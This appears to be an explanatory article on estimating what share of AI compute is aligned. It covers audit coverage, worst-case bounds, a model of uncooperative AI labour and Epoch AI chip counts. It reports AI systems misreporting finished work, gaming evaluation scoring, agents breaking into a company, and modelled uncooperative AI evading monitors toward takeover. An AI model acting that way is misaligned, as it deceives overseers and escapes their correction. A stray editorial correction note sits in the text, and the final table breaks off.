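# Unaudited AI use and estimates of how much AI compute is aligned

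## What an aligned-share estimate is and what it leaves out

An aligned-share estimate is an answer to a simple question: of all the AI running today, how much does what people want? The aligned share is the fraction of AI compute, or of AI work, done by systems that act as the relevant people wish. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of it that goes into training or running AI models. In principle the calculation is a weighted average. Give each deployment of AI, numbered *i*, a size *wᵢ*, find the fraction *aᵢ* of its work that goes as people wish, and then

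aligned share = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Chip sales and company disclosures give rough estimates of the amounts of compute. The aligned fractions are harder to estimate because someone has to examine what the systems do, and much AI runs where outsiders cannot observe it.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the aligned share; repeated searches of the web and preprint servers found none. The nearest match is theoretical. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of aligned and self-directed AI instances under natural selection, draws the model's parameters at random, and counts how often the aligned share ends up above the level required for human survival. This happened in 1.5 percent of draws with one choice of distributions, and in 62.9 to 88.9 percent with three of the four parameter ranges relaxed. The result therefore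 depends heavily on the assumptions, and none of these figures comes from observing a running system. Incident counts don't provide the share either. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, but calculating a share would also require the total number of uses.

### Training, inference and open weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and add many of their safeguards. Training includes both pre-training and post-training.

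Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Chatbots use inference for every answer, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use it for every step. Inference is usually measured in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads or writes.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A user with some skill can remove the safeguards by training the copy further or by deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. People often call the result an "uncensored" model.

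Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the user owns or rents. The model's developer then sees nothing of the use.

### The choice of unit

An estimator has to decide what to count, and the candidates are chips, tokens, tasks and economic value.

Chips are the easiest to count. The research organisation Epoch AI converts different AI chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by rated 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. But chips are used for much more than answering users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. It is not obvious what an "aligned" training run would be, so an estimator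 who counts chips must either invent a standard for about half of OpenAI's compute or leave that half out and say so. It is also unclear which systems to count. Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory leave out "core business" systems such as ad recommendation, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that this distinction is not necessarily clean.

Tokens are closer to the work itself, but they leave out most research computing and give a line of small talk the same weight as a command that deletes a database. Counting tasks is closer to what people care about, though it requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. Economic value would weight tasks by importance, but most uses of AI aren't priced individually.

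An estimate of the aligned share can depend heavily on whether it counts tasks or tokens. Suppose a firm's chatbot handles 1,000 short questions properly, while its coding agent cheats on one long job that uses as many tokens as all the questions combined. The firm's aligned share is 99.9 percent by tasks (1,000 out of 1,001) but 50 percent by tokens.

Some evidence suggests that real systems lean the same way. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, disputes the view, common among AI company employees, that current systems genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. It describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measured rate. If the pattern holds, the aligned share will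 be lower when counted in tokens than when counted in tasks, because large tasks use more tokens.

### Whose wishes count

Calling an AI system "aligned" requires saying with whom. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that these can be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For estimates of an aligned share, it is useful to distinguish the operator who runs the system, the user who gives it instructions, and the public who live with the results.

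A figure such as "90 percent aligned" has no meaning until its author says whose wishes it counts. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and has it write messages that trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. The model does exactly as told, so all of its output counts as aligned if the share is based on users' wishes, and none of it does if the share is based on the public's. If an unmodified model refuses the same request, its output is aligned with the public's wishes but not the user's. Both cases could involve the same hardware and the same number of tokens.

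The same split occurs on commercial services. After an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok complied when users asked it to sexualise images of real women and minors, and TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The interests of operators and users can also conflict, as when a shop's chatbot follows the shop's instructions to hide a cheaper product from a customer.

One common definition hides all this in a pronoun. 

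[Correction: the last line above contains a broken source marker and should be deleted. The paragraph below replaces it.]

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, that an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. The definition doesn't specify who "we" are, so a fraudster's model counts as aligned if "we" means its users, but not if "we" means everyone else.

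The wish also has to be on record before the result is known. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, which makes it easy to reconstruct afterwards. Outcomes alone do not show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. For example, a scam message that nobody falls for still goes against the public's wishes. Since the public has no single set of wishes, anyone making an estimate needs a written stand-in, such as a law or a published usage policy.

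### What an audit covers

Use of a model counts as audited when someone outside the operator has examined the model's behaviour in that setting and published a result. The result may appear in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) or come from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or another outside reviewer. System cards are the weakest evidence because the developer is judging its own product, unless the card includes outsiders' tests. A card without such tests is not enough for the developer's internal use to count as audited.

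This is a low bar. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "auditing" in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

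Even a good audit applies only to the version and setup it tested. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and other components. A filter that blocks harmful output may be part of the system and therefore absent when the same model runs elsewhere. Small changes to a model can also affect its reliability. In one study they cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Users can sometimes get around safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes in models, software and user behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

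Another gap is timing, because outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

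The rate of misbehavior in a test also may not match the rate in ordinary use. The testing startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that across 25 scenarios the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* dates the results to 1 December 2026. The 0.8 percent can't be used as the misaligned share of Astra's real workload, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to expose cheating and nobody knows how common such situations are in ordinary use. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes the same point about the more alarming findings of lying and blackmail, many of which come from staged experiments.

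### Sorting the unaudited compute

Three kinds of use are especially hard for outsiders to examine: internal deployment by developers, open-weight models with safeguards removed, and undisclosed deployments by states or criminals. Internal deployment here means a developer's use of its own models for its own work, whether or not customers can use them too. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only to their developer.

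The categories overlap if an estimator sorts compute by who the user is. A criminal may use a commercial chatbot, a downloaded uncensored model or a private system, and counting all three under "criminal use" would count some of the same chips twice. Sorting by who can inspect the use puts each piece of compute in only one category.

| Example | Who can inspect it | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
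| A state hacker uses a commercial chatbot | The provider, through its logs | The provider's logged traffic |
| A developer's engineers run its model on company code | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Internal deployment |
| A fraudster runs a publicly posted uncensored model on a rented server | Anyone can test the model; only the fraudster sees the use | Modified open-weight models |
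| An intelligence agency runs an unannounced model on its own machines | Only the agency | Undisclosed state or criminal use |

State hackers are the case most likely to cause confusion, because their purpose is secret but the provider has a record of their requests and can investigate them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies have found, in their own security analyses, state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Logged traffic is not automatically audited, since a provider may never publish what it finds, but someone other than the user still holds the evidence.

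Internal deployment compute stays in that category even when outside assessors gain more access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. OpenAI's internal deployment compute becomes audited only where the assessors examine a use and publish what they find.

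Unaudited AI use can be aligned. A developer's internal model may be fixing bugs exactly as its engineers ask. People self-host open-weight models to keep sensitive data off other companies' servers, or to adapt them to languages that commercial products serve badly, and outsiders can see no more of this work than they can of a fraudster's. A model that has been audited may still behave badly. Gray Swan examined Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that it cheated in most of the test scenarios. For unaudited use, the fraction *aᵢ* is unknown and could be anywhere between zero and one.

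## How unaudited use widens the estimate

Dividing AI use into an audited and an unaudited part reduces the weighted average to two terms. Let *u* be the unaudited fraction of all use, *a* the fraction of audited use that goes as the relevant people wish, and *b* the same fraction for unaudited use. The aligned share is then

*S* = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*

Outsiders can estimate *u* and *a* but not *b*. Because *b* is a fraction, though, it can't be below zero or above one. Setting it to zero gives the lowest possible aligned share and setting it to one gives the highest:

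(1 − *u*)*a* ≤ *S* ≤ (1 − *u*)*a* + *u*

The width of the estimate's range equals *u*, the share of AI use that is unaudited. If that share is 40 percent, the range spans 40 percentage points, however well the audited systems behave.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such ranges in 1989, for data with missing outcomes. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, states the bound for the probability of any event. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the range that needs no assumptions "worst case bounds" because it is the widest range that fits the data. The data alone cannot narrow this range further, because every value in it is consistent with everything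 the auditors saw.

Auditing more of the same systems doesn't narrow the range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. A thousand more tests of a public chatbot would make the estimate of *a* more precise but would not change *u*.

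Election polls show how large the difference can be. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalyzes a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, Donald Trump had 54.4 percent, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4 percent of the voters the pollsters tried to reach had responded. The estimate became 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points, when the paper assumed nothing about how the others would have answered. Even an unlimited number of respondents at the same response rate would not have reduced that margin.

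Such results have discouraged statisticians. In 1954, William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys, but Cochran later played it down because the values were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice, because they often include zero. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data support, and that researchers who want a narrower one should state the assumptions that produce it.

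### Narrowing the range with assumptions

As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of AI use is unaudited (*u* = 0.4) and that 95 percent of audited use goes as people wish (*a* = 0.95). Audited, aligned use then makes up 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 of the total. Each further assumption about *b* narrows the range.

| Assumption about unaudited use | Range of *b* | Range of the aligned share |
|---|---|---|
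| None | 0 to 1 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| It is no better aligned than audited use | 0 to 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| It is also at least half aligned | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| It is also at most 10 points worse than audited use | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| It is exactly as well aligned as audited use | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The ceiling in the second row removes only two points, because audited use is already close to fully aligned. The floor of one half removes another 20 points. When audited systems do well, nearly all the uncertainty is about how bad the unaudited ones might be, so the assumed floor matters most.

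The table also treats *u* as known. If the estimator knows only that *u* lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the range in the first row widens to 0.475–0.975.

The ceiling is the better justified of the two. Operators have reasons to show outsiders their best-behaved systems, and some unaudited use involves models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. Economists often make assumptions of this form. According to *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and John Pepper introduced them in 2000 by replacing the assumption that two groups have equal average outcomes with the weaker one that one group's average is no higher than the other's.

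But the ceiling holds only if *a* and *b* measure the same thing. An estimator who takes *a* from staged tests like Gray Swan's can't assume that unaudited use is no better, because a model may behave better in routine work than in those tests.

Setting a floor requires evidence from inside the unaudited part, such as a random sample of sessions or logs disclosed in a court case. A commercial argument could also support a floor, because a firm would probably stop paying for a coding agent that failed at most of its tasks. But that argument covers only failures the firm can notice, and it concerns only the firm's wishes. If the share counts the public's wishes, the argument gives no floor when the user is a fraudster.

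Dominitz and Manski add a floor and a ceiling to their poll in the same way. Roughly two-thirds of registered voters identify with a party and split about evenly between the two, so it may be reasonable to assume that Trump's support among non-respondents lay between 30 and 70 percent. This cuts the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7. But the party loyalty figures come from a Pew Research Center poll with a cumulative response rate of 4 percent, so the floor depends partly on another survey that most people didn't answer. A floor for unaudited AI use could have the same weakness if it came from the few firms willing to share their logs.

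Comparing several settings can also narrow the estimate. In Manski's example, three clinicians have patients whose survival probabilities lie somewhere in the ranges 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. An estimator could do the same with three companies that run the same open-weight model for similar customers but disclose different amounts about it. The assumption would fail if only one company had added a filter.

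Audited data can conflict with a claim about the whole population, but they can never disprove an assumption about *b* alone. Manski calls such assumptions non-refutable. In the invented example, the aligned share is at most 97 percent, so a claim that it is 98 percent must be wrong. A claim that unaudited use is 95 percent aligned may also be wrong, but no audit of other systems can show it. Readers have to judge that assumption on its merits. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

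### Why audited use is a poor guide to the rest

People use the last row of the table without noticing. Anyone who reads that 95 percent of tested behaviour was acceptable and concludes that AI is 95 percent aligned has assumed that *b* equals *a*. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what the outcome is. Manski considers it rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. He lists "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding, among the habits that give policy research false certainty.

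The assumption that unaudited deployments resemble audited ones is especially doubtful for AI because operators decide what outsiders may examine. In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 equally sized deployments work as people wish. Operators open 70 percent of the good deployments and 20 percent of the bad ones to auditors, who find that 560 of the 600 they examine, or 93 percent, are aligned. The true share is 80 percent overall and 60 percent among the 400 unexamined deployments. The worst-case range of 56 to 96 percent contains the true figure, but extrapolating from the audited deployments gives an estimate 13 points too high.

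The auditors in this example can't correct the error from their own records. They would need to know how likely operators are to let auditors see a bad deployment compared with a good one, and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that such response rates generally can't be recovered when they depend on the missing outcome. Weighting the audited sample to match the world's mix of countries or industries wouldn't fix the error either, because well-behaved and badly behaved deployments in the same industry would still have different chances of being audited.

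The audited sample can be biased even when companies are honest. A company may let outsiders audit a finished product because it is stable and documented, but keep them away from experimental systems because those change every day. If experimental systems misbehave more often, the audits will understate how often the company's AI misbehaves.

If outside assessors randomly sampled sessions from everything a developer's models did in a month, the unexamined sessions would resemble the examined ones, and it would be reasonable to set *b* equal to *a* for that developer. This would no longer be reasonable if the developer could withdraw sessions from the sample. An access agreement therefore narrows the estimate much more if the assessors, rather than the developer, choose which sessions to examine.

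### Several kinds of unaudited use

The unaudited part is a mixture, and an estimator may know more about some of it than the rest. Give each category of unaudited use a weight *w*, its fraction of all use, and a lowest and highest plausible aligned fraction, *l* and *h*. The aligned share then lies between

(1 − *u*)*a* + Σ *wl*  and  (1 − *u*)*a* + Σ *wh*

and the width of the range is Σ *w*(*h* − *l*). Each category adds its size multiplied by the uncertainty about it. Continuing the first invented example, suppose the unaudited 40 percent divides as follows, with the public's wishes as the standard.

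| Invented category | Weight *w* | Range *l* to *h* | Contribution *w*(*h* − *l*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.0875 |
| Modified open-weight models | 0.05 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Undisclosed state or criminal use | 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |

The aligned share now lies between 0.72 and 0.92. Undisclosed use is less than half the size of internal deployment, but it widens the range more because nothing is known about it. Modified open-weight models lower the estimate but widen the range little, because it is already fairly certain that most of their use goes against the public's wishes.

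Auditing reduces uncertainty most where *w*(*h* − *l*) is largest, provided that an audit is possible. In the example, that quantity is largest for undisclosed use, which outsiders by definition cannot inspect. A full audit of internal deployment would remove almost as much uncertainty, and developers could permit one now.

Splitting the unaudited part into categories narrows the estimate only if each category has a different floor or ceiling. Dominitz and Manski prove the corresponding point for polls, where knowing each respondent's age or sex is useless if the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't respond.

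Knowing why data are missing can help narrow an estimate. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies an HIV survey in Malawi in which some people refused to take part and others had moved away or were temporarily absent. Refusal is more likely than temporary absence to be connected with a person's HIV status, and bounds that treat the two groups differently are narrower. The same reasoning suggests separating AI operators who turned auditors away from those whom no auditor approached.

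### Weighting by influence

So far each unit of use has counted equally. This can mislead because some AI systems help to build later ones. An internal agent that writes training code or generates training data can pass a fault on to a model that millions of people use, while a chatbot that gives one customer a bad answer usually affects only that customer. The section on internal compute covers how much of this work developers have already automated.

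Suppose an estimator gives internal deployment three times the weight of other use. In the invented example, its share of the total rises from a quarter to a half. The range for the aligned share becomes 0.68 to 0.93, and internal deployment contributes 17.5 of the 25 points of width, far more than undisclosed use. Auditors would now have reason to check internal deployment before undisclosed use, rather than after it. The factor of three is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the right one. An estimator can present both versions, because the unweighted one estimates how much of today's AI use goes as people wish, and the weighted one estimates how much of the work that shapes future AI does.

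EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model of the latter in 2026. The group's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* introduces the model in plain language, and a longer post gives the equations. The model covers only the AI labour that goes into producing more AI, and it measures this labour by its effect on progress rather than by chips or tokens, so its results don't estimate the aligned share of all compute.

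The model divides this labour into cooperative work, which tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce successors that resist oversight. Human developers are a third source of labour, fixed in size. Cooperative AI and humans sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative systems also reproduce themselves. Humans and cooperative AI counteract both processes by detecting and repairing misbehaviour.

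In slightly simplified notation, let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *n* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, *k* the leakage rate, *r* the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and *f* the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have both found and fixed. Then

new uncooperative labour = (1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *q*) + *kn* + *rq*]

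The first two terms in the square brackets are leakage from AI and from humans, and the last is self-reproduction. The share *q* moves towards the uncooperative fraction of all new labour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by months, so the pace of progress affects the dates but not the path of *q*.

The central values are *q* = 0.05, *n* = 5, *k* = 0.062, *r* = 1 and *f* = 0.28. With these values in the full equations, about 5 percent of new labour is uncooperative, the same as the existing share, so little changes at first. As AI labour grows, the human contribution becomes negligible. With *n* at zero and the other values unchanged, about 8 percent of new labour is uncooperative and the share starts to climb. This happens because human labour no longer dilutes the uncooperative pool. Humans leak some uncooperative systems but are not themselves part of the pool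 that reproduces.

Detection can also fall behind evasion. In the model, humans and cooperative AI work to improve monitoring, while evasion grows because more automation brings new kinds of failure and uncooperative systems work at hiding. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring, but says it has no strong reason for choosing a factor of two.

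On the central path, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high-risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses that threshold when AI contributes about ten times as much as human developers. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random many times, 35 percent of the resulting paths stayed below 10 percent permanently.

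These are outputs of a model, not measurements, and moderate changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion. The share stays under 10 percent if the leakage rate is halved, if monitoring effort is tripled, or if the self-reproduction rate is below 0.7. Slightly more pessimistic values lead to full takeover by uncooperative systems.

The starting value of 5 percent depends heavily on judgement. EleutherAI began with an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5 percent, drawn from OpenAI's monitoring of deception in ordinary traffic and from Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks. It then assumed that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour and divided 2.5 by 0.5. The evidence for that catch rate is indirect. In tests of AI monitors, catch rates ranged from about 30 to 90 percent, and organisations themselves detect about 43 percent of intrusions into their computer networks. With the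 most pessimistic inputs, the same division gives a starting value of 67 percent.

This correction also matters for audited use, because the worst-case bounds take *a* as given and an audit can miss misbehaviour. If auditors in the first invented example caught only half of the misbehaviour in the systems they examined, *a* would be 0.90 instead of 0.95, and the range would fall from 0.57–0.97 to 0.54–0.94.

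EleutherAI lists many limitations of its model. The most serious is that the model treats all misbehaviour seen today as if it could reproduce itself in later systems. This is mostly untrue at present, though EleutherAI expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could reproduce itself, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5 percent instead of 25. The model also holds leakage and self-reproduction constant, although both might change as AI improves, and assumes that detection never flags cooperative work by mistake. The equations are least reliable when the uncooperative share is large, and EleutherAI considers the model less informative at shares as high as 25 percent. The model also omits cybercrime and cyberwarfare under human direction.

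Some error could be in the other direction. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time, the share of paths that stayed below 10 percent fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and type of the fluctuations.

### Retrospective audits

Even within this model, observers can't be sure whether their path will end well or badly. For every sampled path that ended well, EleutherAI found one that ended badly and whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's throughout. The identification problem therefore also applies to observations made over time.

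EleutherAI's proposed remedy is to audit old models again with new tools. Suppose a developer keeps a 2026 model and the tasks it worked on. In 2027 auditors test it with better methods and find misbehaviour that the original audit missed, and in 2028 they find a little more. If later audits find nothing new, the total is probably close to the model's true rate, and dividing the amount found in the first audit by that total gives the fraction the first auditors caught. Someone estimating aligned compute could then use a measured catch rate for that model instead of assuming one half.

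Some evidence supports the first part of this pattern. In its system cards, Anthropic rescores older models with newer versions of Petri, an automated auditing toolkit, and EleutherAI found that the same model tends to receive a worse score each time. Better detection could explain this, but the AI judges that assign the scores also changed from card to card, so stricter marking could account for part of the change. The scores are the judges' ratings of severity from 1 to 10, so they can't be converted directly into a misbehaviour rate.

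The method depends on what developers keep. EleutherAI recommends preserving model weights, auditing tools and the context in which each model worked. The context is the hardest to save, because agents search the web and the pages they found may have changed since. The saved sample also has to be representative, or the archive will have the same selection problem. The results also arrive late. An audit in 2028 can narrow the range for 2026, but applying it to 2028 requires an assumption about how much has changed since then.

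Archives could also reduce *u* itself. A developer that refuses to let outsiders watch current research might accept an audit of two-year-old sessions, once the commercial secrets in them have lost most of their value. If the auditors chose those sessions at random and published their findings, internal use from 2026 would become audited in 2028.

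## The total: how much AI compute exists and who uses it

The unaudited share *u* and the category weights *w* are fractions of a total, so an estimator has to know how much AI compute exists and who uses it. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which publishes separate data on chip sales, chip owners and chip users. Epoch AI uses the sales figures to estimate the figures for owners and some users, so an error in the sales figures carries over to those estimates.

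### Counting chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing that revenue among chip models, based on Nvidia's statements to investors about its sales, and then dividing each model's share by an estimated price per chip. For 2024, it assumes that each H100 brought in $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of H100 revenue would mean 31,000 to 40,000 chips sold.

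Shipment totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He put shipments outside China through October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.6 million, a difference of about 7 percent.

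Counting other companies' chips takes more guesswork. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and doesn't disclose how many it has. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid its supplier Broadcom about $12 billion for TPUs in 2025, and works out the price per chip from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' counts, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

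Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows how wrong such estimates can be. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million existed, mainly from evidence about a few large data centres. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was almost 80 percent too high, though the error was equivalent to less than 4 percent of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100e using their rated peak speeds. A Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s count as 0.92 million H100e. In practice, memory and the connections between chips also limit how quickly a model produces text. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated 8-bit capacity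 grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips may therefore do more of the world's AI work than their share of H100e suggests.

### From chips sold to chips operating

The total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 is for chips sold. Nvidia accounts for more than 13 million and Google's TPUs for nearly 4 million. Some of these chips were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, so the amount of compute in use was lower than the total.

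Epoch AI adjusts for this by counting only the chips sold by an earlier date. If chips take one quarter to go into operation, the operating stock at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million. A one-quarter delay lowers the total by a fifth because the stock roughly tripled during the year.

There is little evidence on how long chips take to start operating after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, which then needs time to assemble the servers. Delays also vary, so applying one typical figure to every chip can mislead. Suppose 20 million chips have been sold, the total triples each year,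 and two-thirds of chips wait a year while the rest start operating immediately. About 11 million would be operating, but assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give fewer than 7 million.

The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100e, and a rough extrapolation at that growth rate puts the total sold at nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. Newer data are available for some suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's. The best date for comparing users with the total is December 2025, because the estimates of who uses the chips, published in September 2026, end there.

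### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records to trace where chips went, puts about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in China. The two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure smuggling.

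Ownership is a poor guide to what the chips do. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them. It therefore counts a campus in Indiana full of Amazon's chips under Amazon, although Anthropic is the main or only user. The user can also change while the owner stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX, whose own AI developer had been using it. The user matters more than the owner when estimating what share of compute is aligned, because the user decides which models run and holds most of the evidence about how they behave.

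### Cross-checking OpenAI's compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. The data centres it rented could draw 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023. Their capacity tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and had reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025.

Epoch AI converts this power into H100e by working out how many chips it could run. An H100, together with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to equal 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with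 a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

A second estimate is based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025, which would pay for 1.64 million H100e at about $1.70 an hour each. Epoch AI's own spending model gives the same figure, with a 90 percent interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

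The match is useful because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. The power estimate depends on the assumed chip mix, and the spending estimate depends on rental prices. The match also supports the more likely reading of OpenAI's disclosure, that the 1.9 GW covers computing equipment only. If it included cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which is probably below the spending model's whole range.

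The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, when the one based on spending is 506,000 H100e and the one based on power is 384,000. Neither method measures how busy the chips were.

Both estimates probably leave out compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks this could equal up to about 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet, or roughly 0.4 million H100e. An estimator can count this compute under OpenAI, when grouping by model, or under Microsoft, when grouping by operator, but not under both.

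### The other frontier developers

The September 2026 estimates from Epoch AI cover the five developers that it considers the best supplied with compute.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
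| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate by OpenAI |
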